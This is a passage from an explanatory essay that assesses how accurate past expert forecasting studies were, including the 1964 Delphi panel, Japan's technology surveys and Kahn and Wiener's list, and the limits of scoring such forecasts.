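| Automatic translation of languages | Early 1970s | Crude systems existed, but good general translation took decades longer |
| A permanent base on the Moon | Early 1980s | Not yet |
| People land on Mars and return | Mid-1980s | Not yet |
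| Controlled fusion power | Mid-1980s | No commercial power station yet |
| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.1 billion |

These few items were not chosen at random, so they don't give a success rate for the whole study. But in every timing error, the panel expected an ambitious project too early. The Moon landing was the exception among the ambitious projects, and in 1964 it already had a budget and a deadline. The Moon base and the Mars landing depended on governments continuing to spend at a similar rate. They did not, and specialists in rocketry had no special knowledge of what Congress would fund in 1975.

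Other forecasts are harder to score. The panel on scientific breakthroughs expected economically useful desalination of seawater by about 1970. By then, desalination plants were supplying drinking water in Kuwait, but the process was still too expensive for most farming. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether this forecast was correct.

### Japan's surveys and later checks

In 1971 Japan's government published the first of its much larger surveys, which it has repeated about every five years. They have typically asked thousands of experts when each of hundreds of possible developments will happen, looking about 30 years ahead.

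A follow-up about two decades after the first survey classed roughly 28 per cent of the forecast developments as fully realised and another 36 per cent as partly realised. The success rate is therefore about 28 per cent or 64 per cent, depending on whether partly realised developments are counted. What counts as "partly" is also a matter of judgement. For example, a cancer treatment that works for one rare tumour could be classed as a partial success or a failure.

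Such a count is also a poor measure of timing, because a development that a panel expected in 1978 still counts as realised if it happened in 1990. The success rate also has no obvious standard of comparison, because organisers can raise it by including more developments that are already close to completion. A fair test would need forecasts of the same events by other people or by another method.

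Ono and Wedemeyer (1994), in *Assessing the Validity of the Delphi Technique*, revisited a 1976 study of the future of communications in Hawaii. They found that its forecasts of trends correlated with later assessments of what had happened, and took this as support for using the method in long-range forecasting. However, forecasts can correlate with outcomes even when they all share the same error. If a panel gave dates for 20 inventions and each arrived exactly ten years after its forecast date, the forecast and actual dates would correlate perfectly.

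Accuracy also varies greatly between fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Although this was not a Delphi study, it's a useful comparison because only two people wrote the list. Richard Albright reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) that judges found fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. A Delphi panel on computing could therefore easily have a better record than a panel on medicine or transport without being better at forecasting.

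All of these checks cover only the forecasts that a panel made, so they leave out developments that nobody proposed. For a small panel, these missing developments may matter more than errors in its dates. A study could be right on all 24 of its items and still have missed the problem that eventually kept the technology out of use.

The Japanese surveys were hundreds of times larger than a panel of seven, and even Gordon and Helmer's panels were about twice that size on average, so we can't tell from their records how well seven people would forecast. The patch organisers could check their own panel after two years, but the total score would be a crude measure. If each of the 24 items independently had an even chance of coming true, anywhere from 7 to 17 would do so about 98 per cent of the time. The organisers would learn more by going through the items one by one to see whose reasons had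 held up.
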